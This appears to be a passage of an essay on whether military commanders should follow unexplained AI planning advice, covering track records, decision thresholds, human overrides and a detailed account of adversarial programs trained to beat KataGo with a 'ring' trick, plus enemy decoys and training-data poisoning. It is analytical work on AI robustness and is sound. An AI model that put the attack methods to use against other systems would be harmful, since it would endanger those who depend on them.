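Soldiers often obey without hearing reasons. A tank crew ordered to enter a town at dawn cannot expect a briefing on the plans that the staff rejected, but they can usually assume that somebody above them has reasons and could explain them later to an inquiry or a family. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (with Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), the philosopher Robert Sparrow says that computers will not be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. He also doubts that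 an occupying army can win over a population if a soldier at a checkpoint can only say "A computer told me to be here". Sparrow and Henschke (2023) had predicted in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that humans would increasingly work under the command of AI in this way.

Simpson could reply that the family can be told that units following the system's plans lose fewer soldiers. That is a real reason, and possibly a better one than many families have received. But it justifies using the system in general, while the duty of care concerns the risk to this crew. A plan can be better than the staff's overall and still contain a pointless danger, such as a tank in a street where it achieves nothing, and low average losses would not reveal that danger.

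Being unable to refuse may even strengthen the soldiers' claim. A patient can protect their own interests by asking questions and saying no, but the crew have to rely on the commander to do this for them. That is difficult if the commander does not know what the risk to the crew is meant to achieve.

Reasons can also help a plan succeed. Suppose the crew find the street full of enemy infantry and lose radio contact. If they know only their route, they can press on or turn back, but if they also know that they must reach the far side before the enemy can block the bridge, they can look for a way around. The U.S. Army's philosophy of mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of an operation and use their initiative, and Wilcox and Metcalf worry that uncritical use of AI will undermine it. The crew in this example need to know the purpose of the move but not how a neural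 network arrived at it, so a commander could insist on knowing the purpose and still accept a black box.

### Can anyone know that the plan is better?

Simpson's duty applies only if the military knows that the plan is better. But Simpson also says that nobody can know this about a particular surprising plan, either beforehand or afterwards. The duty can therefore apply only if the condition refers to how the system's plans perform on average, rather than to a particular plan.

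Nobody can say whether a particular woman in the Swedish breast-screening trial would have done better without AI, but the researchers could compare average results because they had assigned women to the two groups at random. An army can assign plans at random in exercises but can hardly do so in battle. Its knowledge of average results will therefore come mostly from exercises, which Simpson has called an imperfect guide to real operations. It also remains unclear how much an average should influence a commander's decision about one surprising plan.

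Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, doubts that reliability is the right standard for plans. Reliability works for puzzles, which have a correct answer, such as what type of vehicle appears in an image. An enemy's intentions are more like a mystery that more data may never resolve. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have depended on a meaningless correlation. Pfaff would instead judge how well the people and software together make sense of a changing situation and correct themselves over repeated decisions. Pfaff's argument is a good reason to distrust a simple count of wins, particularly a short one, but results are still useful evidence. If one planner's units keep losing in exercises where another's keep winning, luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

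Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, look for a different basis for trust. They compare the commander to the Union general William Sherman in 1863, when Ulysses Grant proposed to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman thought the plan reckless, but he knew Grant and did his part, and the city fell. For AI, they suggest having several independently developed systems work on the same problem. A plan would reach the commander only if the systems converged on it, just as gunners fire only when separate calculations of their aim agree. If the systems disagreed, humans would step in.

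This would catch some errors, especially faults in only one system. But firing calculations have a correct answer, and they can agree while the guns point at the wrong building. If every system receives the same false report about enemy infantry, they may all recommend sending the tank. The check may also reject the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep, since other systems are likely to miss a truly original idea. Sherman also had an advantage that Hill and Blair don't mention, because he knew what Grant was trying to do.

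### A good score on the wrong goal

A system can also surprise people because it is optimising for a different goal from theirs. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it will choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. Simpson thinks this helps to explain its strange moves, because human players like to win by a lot and use the size of their lead as a rough guide to their chances.

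In Go this does no harm, but a commander usually cares about more than whether the mission succeeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that one plan for taking a bridge has a 90 per cent chance of success and would cost about 400 lives, while another has an 89 per cent chance and would cost about 40. A system that ranks plans only by their chance of success will recommend the first. A score that took deaths into account might be

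score = chance of success − w × expected deaths

where w is how much of the chance of success the commander would give up to save one life. The two plans tie when 0.90 − 400w = 0.89 − 40w, so w is about 0.00003. A commander who would give up even 0.003 of a percentage point per life should therefore choose the plan with 40 deaths. Yet if testers counted only successes, the system that recommended the deadlier plan would have the better record.

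Simpson describes simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. The AI favoured shooting while the aircraft flew straight at each other, which human pilots avoid and may not practise in training because they could collide. The program's speed and precision made the shot possible. But a simulated crash kills no pilot, so the program may also have given the risk of collision less weight than an air force would. An observer could not tell from the tactic alone how much came from greater skill and how much from the lower weight given to a crash.

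Simpson recognises that the choice of goal is likely to be "highly consequential" outside games, and the duty to follow a plan already takes account of the risk to soldiers and civilians. The objection therefore makes the condition of known superiority much harder to meet, but it does not refute the argument. The military would have to know that the system does better on everything that matters, including things that are hard to score, such as the political damage from destroying a town. Commanders can partly protect themselves without a mechanistic explanation by asking the developers what the system maximises and having the staff compare the expected losses of its top-ranked plan and the runner-up.

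### Is war too unlike a game?

In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules fix the possible moves, and everyone agrees on who won. In war, enemies hide their forces and invent new weapons, and governments may change their minds about what they are fighting for. A program can win despite hidden information. Simpson notes that AI teams have beaten professionals at Dota 2, a video game that conceals part of the action from each side. But its designers had fixed the rules and defined victory.

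Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, see a more fundamental problem than the complexity of war. They argue that machine learning relies on induction (generalising from past cases), whereas command requires abduction (reasoning from the available facts to their best explanation). For example, if the enemy leaves a bridge standing, a commander has to work out whether this is an oversight, a trap or preparation for a counter-attack. Hunter and Bowen say that more data and computing power cannot turn induction into abduction, so AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command.

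Hunter and Bowen are right that success at Go is poor evidence of skill in command. Their claim that AI faces a permanent limit is much weaker, because the way developers train a network does not settle what it can do. AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, learned without any human games, so it cannot have been copying patterns from human play. People in headquarters also depend on induction. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* notes that military intelligence relies partly on generalising from the enemy's recent operations. Hunter and Bowen regard undecidability as the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. But human commanders have no such procedure either, and a system does not need one to plan better than they do.

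Wilcox and Metcalf accept the argument about abduction and offer evidence from another exercise with Donovan in July 2025. The students, who were Army strategists, had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. None of them considered Taiwan, and the software did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as the software's failure of abduction, but neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. One failure by an old model also cannot show that AI will never be capable of abduction.

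### Commanders are opaque too

If the commander rejects the system's plan, the alternative is a human judgement that may be just as hard to inspect, as London said of doctors. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Kovite, a lawyer in the U.S. Army Reserve, makes the same point about soldiers, citing experiments that include the one with the swapped photographs.

Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Petrov gave clear reasons, including that the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that this feeling influenced the decision more than the reasons did. Even if it did, the reasons were valuable, because another officer could have checked the radar reports and reached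 the same conclusion without the feeling. The case is also a warning against obeying machines, although Simpson could answer that nobody yet knew whether the new detection system was reliable.

In 2015 American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for a similar building nearby, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Ground forces replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. This assumed that the crew were looking at the right compound, which was in doubt. Kovite speculates that a machine would be unlikely to reason so badly. But the exchange also shows a benefit of human reasons, even bad ones, because the crew heard an argument they could have challenged, which a bare recommendation to strike would not have given them.

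Gerras and Hill, in *Meat Versus Machines*, make a stronger case against relying on a commander's instinct. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is predictable, the expert can practise repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear. War seldom meets any of these conditions. Fan Hui was wrong to think move 37 was bad, even though Go meets all three. A commander's feeling that the tank should stay out of the town may deserve less confidence than Fan Hui's judgment did. But the lack of quick, clear feedback in war also makes it harder for developers to establish that their system is better.

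Kovite hopes developers can build AI that explains itself more accurately than people do, and warns that the dangers of giving a machine the wrong objective are "difficult to overstate". Kovite does not conclude that commanders should accept unexplained advice.

### Would a good explanation make the system unnecessary?

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that explainable AI of this kind would defeat its own purpose. An explanation gives people control over a decision only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. A bank employee, for instance, should overrule a program that refuses a loan because of the applicant's height, but may accept a refusal based on the applicant's debts. If the bank already knows which considerations should count, however, a programmer can write them into ordinary software that anyone can check, and the bank doesn't need a model that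 learns from data.

The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because people can often recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of. The brigade's officers may not have considered that the river is shallow where it is wide, but they would see at once why it matters. Robbins accepts that explanations can point people to considerations they had missed, but suggests that people could then test these and write them into ordinary software. A commander with a few hours to decide cannot do that, and even a complete list of relevant facts would not tell a programmer how to weigh the depth of the water against the range of the enemy's guns.

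Robbins also thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Accuracy is enough when software flags a mole as possibly cancerous, because the patient then has a biopsy, and doctors themselves find it hard to say exactly what a malignant mole looks like. A decision that could do serious harm needs reasons, and Robbins would not let an opaque model make it. The order to the tank crew would clearly count as one.

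Robbins argues that a good record cannot supply the missing reasons. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, it would be absurd to tell a worried nurse that this must be right because the best surgeon did it. The example is persuasive because everyone already knows that the sponge will do harm, and this knowledge outweighs the surgeon's record. The rule against sending tanks into towns also has good evidence behind it, but it has exceptions. Before the crew set off, the commander could send a drone over the streets to look for enemy infantry.

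## What a track record says about one surprising recommendation

Until the drone reports back, the commander has little evidence except the system's record. In an invented example, a commander and a system have both made the same 200 decisions in exercises. The commander wrote down each choice before seeing the system's, and umpires ruled on both. The system was right 160 times (80 per cent) and the commander 140 times (70 per cent).

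The system and the commander made the same choice 150 times, and 125 of those choices were right. In the other 50 decisions, the disagreement cases, they would have acted differently. Only one of them was right in each of these cases, the system in 35 and the commander in 15.

Sending the tank into the town is a disagreement case, because the commander would have sent infantry. When the commander and the system agree, the commander would do the same thing without it, so its successes in those cases are no reason to defer to it now. The relevant figure is its record in disagreement cases, 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent, not the 80 per cent a manufacturer would advertise.

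Nobody can work out that figure from the two overall scores. If exactly one side is right in every disagreement, then

system's share of disagreements = ½ + (system's total − commander's total) ÷ (2 × number of disagreements)

With totals of 160 and 140, the system could have been right in 20 out of 20 disagreements or in only 60 out of 100, so an army has to count the disagreements to find out which.

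Real data show a similar drop. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases overall, but in only about 62 per cent of the cases where people disagreed with it, which made up about a third of the total.

Because rejected plans are never carried out, armies will rarely have such a record unless they set out to build one. Staffs would have to commit to their own choice before seeing the system's, as the hypothetical commander did, and have umpires judge both.

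### When the advice is strangest

In 40 of the 50 disagreements, the system recommended an option that the commander had considered and ranked slightly lower. In the other ten, it recommended something that nobody on the staff would have suggested.

| Past decisions | Number | System right | Commander right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 150 | 125 | 125 |
| Mild disagreement | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Surprising recommendation | 10 | 4 | 6 |
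| All | 200 | 160 | 140 |

The system has the better record overall and in mild disagreements, but the commander did better in the ten cases where the system's advice was strangest. Those ten barely affect the overall record of 200 decisions. If the system had been wrong in all of them, it would still have been right 78 per cent of the time.

Faulty map data or a misread report can produce very odd plans, so odd plans may be wrong more often than ordinary ones. But AlphaGo's move 37 was both odd and good, and only a count of a given system's past odd plans can show whether good or bad ones are more common.

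Four right out of ten is too small a sample to show whether the system or the commander does better when the system's advice is surprising. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 74 per cent, so the system might be much worse than the commander in such cases or much better. A system that was really right 70 per cent of the time would score four or fewer out of ten about once in 20 tries. The officers also need to label a recommendation as surprising before they know how it turned out, because if they apply the label only after advice fails, the system will look worse than it is.

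The commander therefore has a record of many loosely similar cases and a few closely similar ones. One compromise is to count the mild disagreements as ten extra cases with their 78 per cent success rate. Adding these to the ten surprising cases gives an estimated success rate of about 59 per cent. The right weight for the mild disagreements depends on how much the two kinds of case have in common, which the commander has to judge.

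The ten surprising cases are relevant even though none involved this tank in this town. The psychologist Gordon Allport, objecting to statistical prediction in the 1940s, argued that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He was right that the individual may differ from the group in ways that matter. But someone who does not know the differences still has to decide, and the group's record is better than nothing. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) argues that doctors likewise have to rely on results from groups, because nobody can know in advance how much a treatment will help or harm one patient.

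### What a mistake would cost

Whether 70 per cent is good enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the system is right, L the loss from wrongly following it and M the loss from wrongly refusing. Following has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and refusing has an expected loss of p × M. If exactly one of the two options is right, the commander should follow the system when

p > L ÷ (L + M)

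Doctors have used a rule of this form since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In their version, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above H ÷ (H + B), where H is the harm of treating someone healthy and B is the benefit of treating someone ill.

If both mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50 per cent, and the commander should follow a system that is right in 70 per cent of disagreements. If losing the tank and its crew would be three times as bad as missing the opportunity, the bar rises to 75 per cent, and the commander should not follow the system. A commander who used the system's overall accuracy of 80 per cent would wrongly follow it.

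Sometimes a lower bar is appropriate. If wrongly refusing would be twice as bad as wrongly following, perhaps because the enemy would close the only bridge, the bar drops to 33 per cent. The commander should then follow the system even if it has only a 40 per cent chance of being right.

The commander may also be able to check before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for when a doctor should test. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, treat without testing. Suppose a drone flight would settle whether the tank plan is right, and that the delay and exposure would add a loss of 0.15 × M. With L still three times M, the flight is worthwhile whenever p is between 15 and 95 per cent. At 70 per cent, it cuts the expected loss from 0.7 × M to 0.15 × M. Having time for the flight therefore matters far more here than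 whether the system's success rate is 70 or 75 per cent.

The formula is simpler than most real decisions, because both plans might fail, or both might work with different losses. It can also lead to double counting, a problem Djulbegovic and colleagues describe in medicine. If the umpires marked a plan as wrong because it led to too many deaths, the commander should not count those deaths in both p and L.

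### How many trials would be enough?

Some mistakes are so harmful that following the system is justified only if it is almost certain to be right. If wrongly following it could destroy a battalion, L might be 99 times M. The system would then have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect record takes a long time to show this. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a rate of 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, once that rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time:

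0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but these records were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of patients.

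The invented system made a surprising recommendation in one decision out of 20, so it would need about 6,000 decisions to produce 300 surprising ones. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 surprising cases. Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was as low as that of human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. An enemy can also make a long record worthless, as researchers did when they built opponents specifically to beat strong Go programs.

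*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that assuming the worst failure rate the record allows can backfire when someone uses that figure to make a decision. After 30 clean trials, the rule of three gives a worst plausible failure rate of 10 per cent. A commander who treated this as the real rate would refuse the system's advice whenever accepting it required more than a 90 per cent chance that it was right, and refusing can also lead to deaths. The paper recommends a candid best estimate that draws on everything already known, such as results from similar tasks. That is sound advice for a decision, but an enthusiastic developer could supply a flattering starting estimate, so the commander should ask where the estimate came from.

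### What an explanation is worth

The same arithmetic can put a price on an explanation. Suppose that explanations would let the commander reject half of the system's wrong proposals in disagreement cases, but would also lead the commander to reject a tenth of the right ones. If the system is right in a share q of disagreements, the commander will end up with the right choice in a share of

0.9q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

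For the system in the example, q is 70 per cent, and success in disagreements rises to 78 per cent. An explainable system that was right in only 50 per cent of disagreements would give the commander a 70 per cent success rate in those cases, the same as following the black box every time. If the cases of agreement stayed the same, the explainable system would be right in 150 of the 200 decisions and the black box in 160, yet the commander would do equally well with either. London would then be wrong to accuse people who prefer the less accurate model of lethal prejudice.

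Explanations are worth more when the stakes are uneven. If L is three times M, the commander should refuse the black box in every disagreement, because 70 per cent is below the bar. But if explanations helped the commander weed out proposals at these rates, about 81 per cent of the remaining ones would be right, and the commander could follow those. Over 50 disagreements, the expected loss would fall from 35 × M to 26 × M.

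These results depend on the assumed rates. If explanations led the commander to reject a tenth of the right proposals and only a tenth of the wrong ones, success would fall to 66 per cent, below the black box's 70 per cent.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) also value explanations by how much they improve decisions. They begin with an ideal reasoner who sees all the system's inputs and its output, and knows how both relate to the truth. An explanation cannot improve this reasoner's decisions, because software computes it from the same inputs and output. It can help real people because they do not extract all the information in the data.

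A commander is far from this ideal, because the system may have processed thousands of reports that no officer has read. A line such as "no infantry seen in the streets since dawn" would then be new information that the staff could check.

Guo and colleagues suggest estimating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. Researchers first estimate how good decisions would be with perfect use of the available information, and then how close people come without help. If officers already use nearly everything in the data, no explanation of this kind will improve their decisions much. If there is a gap, researchers can give explanations to a random subset of officers and compare their results with those of the rest. Such a trial would measure gains like the eight points in the invented example. Real gains have often been disappointing, and a review of 370 studies that Guo and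 colleagues cite found no significant improvement on average.

### Meehl's broken leg

A commander may also have a reason to override the system that has nothing to do with how it works. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in a 1954 book, gave a well-known example. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a friend reports that the man has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, however good its record, because it left out a fact that settles the matter.

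Meehl did not defend expert intuition. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, when researchers had carried out 136 comparisons of experts with formulas. No more than 5 per cent favoured the experts, though some of the others may have found no difference.

Suppose a patrol has just seen enemy infantry with anti-tank weapons in the town, and the system's data are from yesterday. The commander has found a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the system lacks. The sponge in Robbins's surgical example is another. The general rule against sending tanks into towns doesn't count, because the system may already have allowed for it. The commander's surprise doesn't count either, because the staff were just as surprised by the four strange recommendations that turned out to be right.

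To recognise a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the system lacks, a commander has to know which facts the system used and how old they are. Even for a black box, the staff can check this by comparing the dates of the reports it used with the dates of their own, because the check requires only the system's inputs.

### How often do overrides help?

Experts often think a case is an exception to the usual pattern when it isn't. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or commit a crime, and a judge can override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

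The researchers faced the same difficulty as an army with a rejected plan, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could use the results of those releases to help fill in the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to avoid mistaking leniency for poor prediction. In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent.

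The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants. Their use of facts that the algorithm lacked seems to have set the better judges apart. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. A commander who lost a tank in a town last week could easily overreact in the same way.

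*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also reports that judges often override algorithms. In one study of sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. Few of these departures can have been responses to a rare, decisive fact that the algorithm lacked.

Other experts have used their discretion better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

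The size of the override may matter too. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, whose staff had adjusted an average of 75 per cent of the software's forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large adjustments only when they have reliable information, because managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong.

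This may not favour a commander who rejects a strange plan, even though the rejection is a large override. Rejecting a tank attack that every textbook advises against takes little courage because, as Simpson noted, the decision is easy to defend. A commander who fears blame may therefore refuse plans carelessly, although the same fear discouraged careless adjustments in the companies. One of Fildes and Goodwin's recommendations, to record an explicit reason for every adjustment, would help.

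In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people were too reluctant to change their minds. They adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. A commander who behaved this way in the invented example would be right in about 24 of the 50 disagreements, compared with 35 for one who always followed the system.

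Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, to break the tie. In their analysis, decisions made this way were more accurate than those made with ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. A headquarters could easily do the same with a second officer. This would probably help least with the strangest plans, because the second officer has had the same training as the commander.

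People can also correct a system's inputs instead of rejecting its output. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where an algorithm managed the stock. Letting merchants change the sales forecasts fed into the algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with full automation. A commander who knows that the streets are no longer empty could likewise have the staff correct the enemy positions entered in the system and run it again for a new plan.

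## Go programs beaten by opponents built to beat them

Correcting the system's inputs helps only when the staff know what has changed. Success rates have a similar weakness, because they predict future performance only if the next decision resembles the ones already counted, and an enemy has good reason to make it different. By adapting or deceiving, an opponent can create conditions unlike those in the tests, which is called adversarial novelty. Some of the clearest measurements of the damage it can do come from the game of Go.

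### An opponent trained on one victim

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with search and learned by playing against itself. With 4,096 steps of search per move, it plays far better than the best humans.

The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage was that it could use a copy of KataGo to get the network's evaluation of any position, though it could not read the network's weights. Researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. KataGo also stayed the same throughout, while a human opponent might have adapted.

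A program trained by self-play chooses its moves as if its opponent would play the way it does. The attacker instead trained against a copy of KataGo that did not change, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because it began with random weights, it would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early, weaker version and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

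The attacker first found a crude trick, which was to get KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points and so end the game. The trick worked in 99.9 per cent of games, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

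### The ring

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounded and captured the ring. Human players would avoid this mistake. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

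| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Searching more before each move helped KataGo, but it still lost most games at 10 million steps, a search that takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker never became good at Go, and amateurs could beat it, even though KataGo beats professionals.

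One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then used it without help from a computer. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Other players used the ring against several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The attacking software did less well against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But Wang and colleagues warn that somebody could learn an attack on a public system and use it against a secret one. That matters for armies, which will try to keep their software secret.

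### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one updated version. But after more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 search steps, still by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more such positions, but a new attacker still beat it in 56 per cent of games when it searched 65,536 steps. Another attacker used an unrelated trick against the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give up two stones in a position where the rules then stopped KataGo from taking one back. This attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, enough for superhuman play, but won less often when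 KataGo searched more deeply.

The team then ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 steps, after using only 26 per cent as much computing. A separate attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate defenders, won 81 per cent at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The new rings looked only subtly different from the old ones to a human, but the defender had not learned to recognise them all.

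The researchers tested whether the weakness came from the type of neural network, which might judge small patches of the board well and large shapes badly. They trained a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, until it was good enough to beat professionals, but an attacker still won 78 per cent of games against it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who plays this way.

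Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expected them to be unusually robust, because a Go program is far better than any human, faces a limited set of legal moves and is trained for a contest from the start. A military system usually has none of these advantages. The experiments do not show that every military system has a weakness as bad as the ring, but they make it unsafe to infer from a high win rate that a system has no such weakness.

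### What an average can hide

A little arithmetic shows why KataGo's excellent record gave no warning. Suppose that testers sort situations into kinds. Then

average failure rate = sum of (share of tests × failure rate) over all the kinds

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any one kind of situation, therefore,

failure rate ≤ average failure rate ÷ share of tests

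Suppose the brigade's system fails in 1 per cent of its tests. If night crossings make up 10 per cent of the tests, it fails in at most 10 per cent of night crossings. If they make up only 1 per cent, it could fail in all of them. If the tests included no night crossings, the average failure rate does not measure how the system performs in them.

An ordinary opponent will seldom stumble into a rare situation where the system fails, but an opponent who has searched for and found one can try to create it every time. The average success rate against ordinary opponents therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate against an opponent who searches for failures. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because three hundred trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent only if future cases come from the same mix as the trials.

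This breaks one of London's conditions for relying on medical AI, that developers test a system on data reflecting the places where doctors will use it. The Swedish screening programme could come close to meeting that condition, because next year's mammograms will look much like this year's. In war the enemy helps choose the conditions of use, and may do so after studying the system. The enemy can also get around London's requirement for continued audit by waiting to exploit a serious weakness until the battle that matters most.

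### Decoys, false data and unfamiliar angles

Suppose the enemy has a copy of the brigade's system and has learned that it avoids crossings within range of artillery. The enemy places dummy guns near the ford and the damaged bridge, and hides its real guns along the widest stretch of the river so that it looks unguarded. The system might then recommend crossing there with a high score, much as KataGo predicted a win while its ring was in danger. A surprising recommendation could be a brilliant idea or the result of enemy deception.

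An enemy could also corrupt the data a system learns from. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that its 2025 research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests such attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

New tactics can cause failures without deception, even if the enemy doesn't know the software exists. If an army starts supplying its front line with small drones, software trained to look for lorries may report that a well-supplied unit is running out of ammunition.

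Weather and viewing angles can also put a system in conditions that its tests didn't cover. In one of the U.S. Air Force's planning experiments, the AI made subtle mistakes, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An enemy could exploit such a mistake by waiting for that weather.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described a failure of this kind in a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well in perfect conditions, on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not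 Great At Tactical Targeting*. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its confidence estimate was 90 per cent.

No enemy had interfered, and the missiles had not changed. A commander relying on the confidence score would have had no warning, although a record of which sensor had supplied the data could have given one. More varied training data might also have helped, but armies cannot always get it. Fudzilla cites a 2020 report by the researcher Missy Cummings on this problem. Developers of driverless cars can collect the data they lack, while a military may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles.

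The 2021 program was experimental and is now old, but later figures for a system in use show a similar drop in accuracy. Military Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 on Maven, the U.S. military's system for identifying objects in imagery. Overall, Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was right less than 30 per cent of the time. Newer versions may do better. A commander deciding whether to prefer the analysts on a foggy day would also need to know how much fog reduces their accuracy.

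### Systems that recognise a test

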